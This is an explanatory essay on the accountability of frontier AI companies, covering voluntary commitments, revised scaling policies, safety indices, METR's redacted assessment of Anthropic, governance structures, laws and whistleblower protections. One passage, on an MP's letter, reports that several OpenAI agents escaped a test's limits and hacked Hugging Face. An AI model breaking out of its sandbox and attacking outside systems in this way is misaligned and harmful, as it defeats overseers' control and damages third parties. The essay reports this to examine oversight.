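The Seoul commitments had no penalty either, and people disagree about what would count as breaking them. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety information until weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. The commitments called for transparency but set no deadline, so both sides could defend their interpretations.

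A more specific promise is easier to check, at least for insiders. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Outsiders could not see how the company allocated its computing power, so they learned about the shortfall only because former employees talked to a journalist.

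Politicians have begun to doubt that developers' promises are enough. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to Britain's AI minister, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked about an incident that July. Several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient, and whether developers had to report such incidents at all.

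### Changing the rules

Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard it was about to apply. In February 2026, it replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

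OpenAI revised its equivalent policy in April 2025. The new version allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risk had changed, and would announce the decision publicly.

The companies argue that a developer that stops alone makes no one safer if less careful competitors carry on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time in 2026 that unilateral commitments made little sense in those conditions. The argument is serious, but the same competition existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. People who gave the company credit for the promise were relying on something that lasted only until it became hard to keep.

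Even so, abandoning a promise openly is better than quietly breaking it. On Hawley's account, a trustworthy party avoids commitments it can't keep, and a company that discovers it has made one should say so. The announcement is more reassuring if it comes long before the old rule would have constrained the company. Outsiders seldom know when a rule would take effect, because that depends on what the company's unreleased models can do. Neither company faced any penalty for its revisions apart from criticism.

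### Disclosures and league tables

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, regularly scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 out of 100, compared with 58 for those in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

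The index's fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in behaviour, because the researchers had added harder indicators and graded some secretive companies for the first time. The index also measures openness, not safety, so a company could score well by disclosing everything about an unsafe model, though this would give critics evidence against it.

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade AI developers' conduct directly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts reviewed evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, drawing on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. They gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D or D−. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

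The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and a panel chosen by an industry group might have given higher marks. The experts also had to rely largely on what companies wrote about themselves, so a careful company that ignored the questionnaire could score lower than a careless one with a good policy team.

OpenAI came first in Wang's study and IBM in the transparency index, while Anthropic had the highest score in the safety index. These results are compatible because each measured different things, but a company can usually find a favorable ranking to advertise. Embarrassment is the only penalty for a bad score, and the transparency index suggests that large developers may do just enough to avoid it, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, finished in the middle.

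### What METR saw at Anthropic

Scores based on public documents can't reveal what a company has left out. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It argues that evaluators can see that information instead and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says they need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate.

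METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build better models, a company's abilities may grow faster than its safeguards or anyone's capacity to regulate it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

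Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. This avoids the problem with Enron's auditor, which depended on its client's fees. But METR does depend on companies for access. It says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and free use of their models. If METR antagonized all five companies, it could lose access to many of the models it evaluates.

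In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

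One basis for the estimate is a capability index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower all-developer figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

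METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. The company's August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unpublished version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

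The public sentence was not false, since it agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left readers more confident than the company was that the figure was below two, and so understated the acceleration. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

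METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. An evaluator that publishes such criticism is more believable when it says that risks are low. Anthropic also deserves some credit for inviting METR back afterwards.

METR's November finding may have harmed Anthropic less than it seems, though. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors could easily read "improving twice as fast" as good news. The finding also supported chief executive Dario Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down. The criticism of the risk report is better evidence of METR's independence, because it is harder to see what Anthropic gained from it.

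### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

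The terms have varied between assessments. For a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a first draft that Anthropic could review and edit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR relied on | Anthropic's power over the text |
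|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Mainly the company's test scores, a questionnaire and one interview, plus ten working days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal version of the August risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

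Readers therefore saw the least of the evidence behind the assessment whose evaluators had the best access. The closer evaluators get to a company's secrets, the more there is to redact, so readers can't judge the quality of an assessment from the number of redactions alone.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the report without redactions. Pip White, who runs Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

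Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He pointed out that a reason for not publishing information does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's explanation strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

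Anthropic's reason is partly about safety, because a company that thinks AI is advancing too fast should not want to help others advance faster. But a company protecting its lead would give the same reason. Letting a committee read the missing pages in confidence would help separate the two motives, since members with expert advice could see whether the pages contained methods others could copy or only embarrassing facts. However, the committee might leak the pages, and the risk grows as more people have access.

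The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report at all. He suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version. Anthropic could refuse a British committee's letter with little consequence, whereas defying a subpoena could lead to contempt proceedings.

### What an outside assessor can vouch for

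METR can vouch that its staff saw extensive internal data, that its published conclusions reflect what they saw, and that the missing evidence exists and what its general nature is. For readers without inside access, this is much better than having only the company's word.

It is harder for METR to vouch that it saw everything important. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. After an earlier review of an Anthropic report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them. Its staff can look for inconsistencies between documents and interviews, but a determined company could prepare both so that they agree.

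METR also cannot settle what the hidden evidence means. It writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine them. Other experts would normally help by debating the data, but a second team could repeat METR's calculations only if Anthropic gave it access too. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

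An assessment of acceleration also covers only that subject, and gives no assurance that Anthropic protects its weights, treats customers' data properly or will slow down if the acceleration continues. A reader who concluded from METR's report that "Anthropic has been audited" would be making the same mistake as the investors who were reassured by the SEC's examinations of Madoff.

If METR turns out to be wrong, it loses credibility but owes nobody compensation, so in Coleman's terms it is an adviser, not a guarantor. If Anthropic withdraws access, METR's only sanction is to tell the public. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but they can still largely choose which ones. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined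 to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. In December, a minister told MPs in a written answer (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release and has a strong relationship with Anthropic. Both statements can be true, because a voluntary arrangement allows a company to skip a test without ending the relationship.

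### The cryptography statement

In a second case, the companies withheld even more, for a better reason. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

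Publishing a method for breaking encryption in current use would help criminals, so a trustworthy company would withhold it. But an untrustworthy company could use the same secrecy to exaggerate a discovery and advertise its models, and readers who had only the company's statement could not tell which had happened.

They had more evidence, because the US and British governments had already commented. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the Americans (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption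 threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The two governments' confirmations are strong evidence that the weaknesses are real. Neither government has an obvious reason to invent a flaw in the encryption that its own agencies use, and both employ people who can check the mathematics. The confirmations are not fully independent, however, because the British agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The information passed from the companies to Washington, then to London, and then to the public.

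Whitehouse vouched for the discovery but not for how the companies had handled it. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but give no dates, so only the US government can judge that claim. The public also has to trust that nobody has stolen the findings.

Some of the companies' conduct will be visible, though. Both have promised to move their own systems to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Security researchers can test from outside which encryption a public website accepts, so they will be able to check part of this. No authority will fine the companies if they are late, but a delay would leave their own secrets exposed, so they have a strong interest in being on time. Hardin's theory explains this kind of commitment best.

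### Who controls the companies?

Another way to make promises believable is to give someone without a financial interest the power to enforce them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later controlled a company whose investors could earn only limited profits. The main test of this arrangement came in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it depended on people who opposed his removal.

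In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring proceed subject to conditions. On safety and security matters, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model.

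OpenAI argues that it needs enormous sums to pursue its mission and could not raise them under a limit on profits. Critics answer that the old limit would have sent any vast profits to the public, and that most members of the foundation's board also sit on the company's. The conditions do at least give two public officials grounds to sue if OpenAI breaks them. But the officials might not notice a breach, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a safety committee that never stops anything is lax or has nothing to object to.

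Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it described a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but a special class of stock lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. However, a large enough majority of ordinary shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trustees are weakest when investors unite against them.

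In Delaware, where both companies are registered, only shareholders with a substantial holding, not the public who are supposed to benefit, can sue directors for neglecting a public benefit. Similarly, Anthropic says that the company and long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the terms of its trust. This means that if directors put profit first, most of the people with the right to object would share in that profit.

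### Laws on frontier developers

Unlike all these arrangements, legal duties still bind a company when they become inconvenient. Three sets of rules now matter most to developers of the most capable models.

| Rules | Main duties | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
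| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, with a code of practice | Document models and, for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 makes a large developer's own promises legally enforceable. The company decides what its safety framework contains, but the state's attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't do what the framework says. This fixes one weakness of the Seoul commitments, which nobody could enforce, but a company can still weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a fine might also lead a cautious company to write a vaguer framework.

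The rule against misleading statements would be hard to apply to a case like Anthropic's August report. The law exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances, and a company could point out that its best estimate really was below two. It is easier to catch the worst offenders, such as a developer that reported no incidents when its own records listed several.

The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of a year's revenue, whereas a 3% fine is $600 million. A company that cared only about money would ignore the Californian fine if following its framework delayed a profitable model by even a day. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might deter it more, as might the chance that a court in a later negligence case would treat the violation as evidence against it.

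The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, not the code itself, so signing adds little risk.

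Enforcement also depends on officials who are independent of the companies. In her letter of September 2026, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford was taking a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds advanced research, including a good deal of AI research. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. ARIA does not regulate AI, but Clifford had also been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

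### Whistleblowers

Regulators and evaluators often need an employee to tell them what to look for, as outsiders did with OpenAI's promise of computing power. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. A company that wants outsiders to trust it has a reason to avoid such agreements, because outsiders can't treat former employees' silence as evidence of good conduct when those employees could lose money by speaking.

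SB 53 now forbids developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and keep the employee informed about how the report is handled. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the company pays the legal costs if the employee wins.

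These protections cover only staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An engineer who discovered that a company had quietly cut its safety team's computing power would have to connect the cut to such a risk, or to a breach of another law, to be protected when reporting it. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and each member state sets its own penalties for retaliation. It covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees, which is useful when a developer hires outside firms to do much of its testing.
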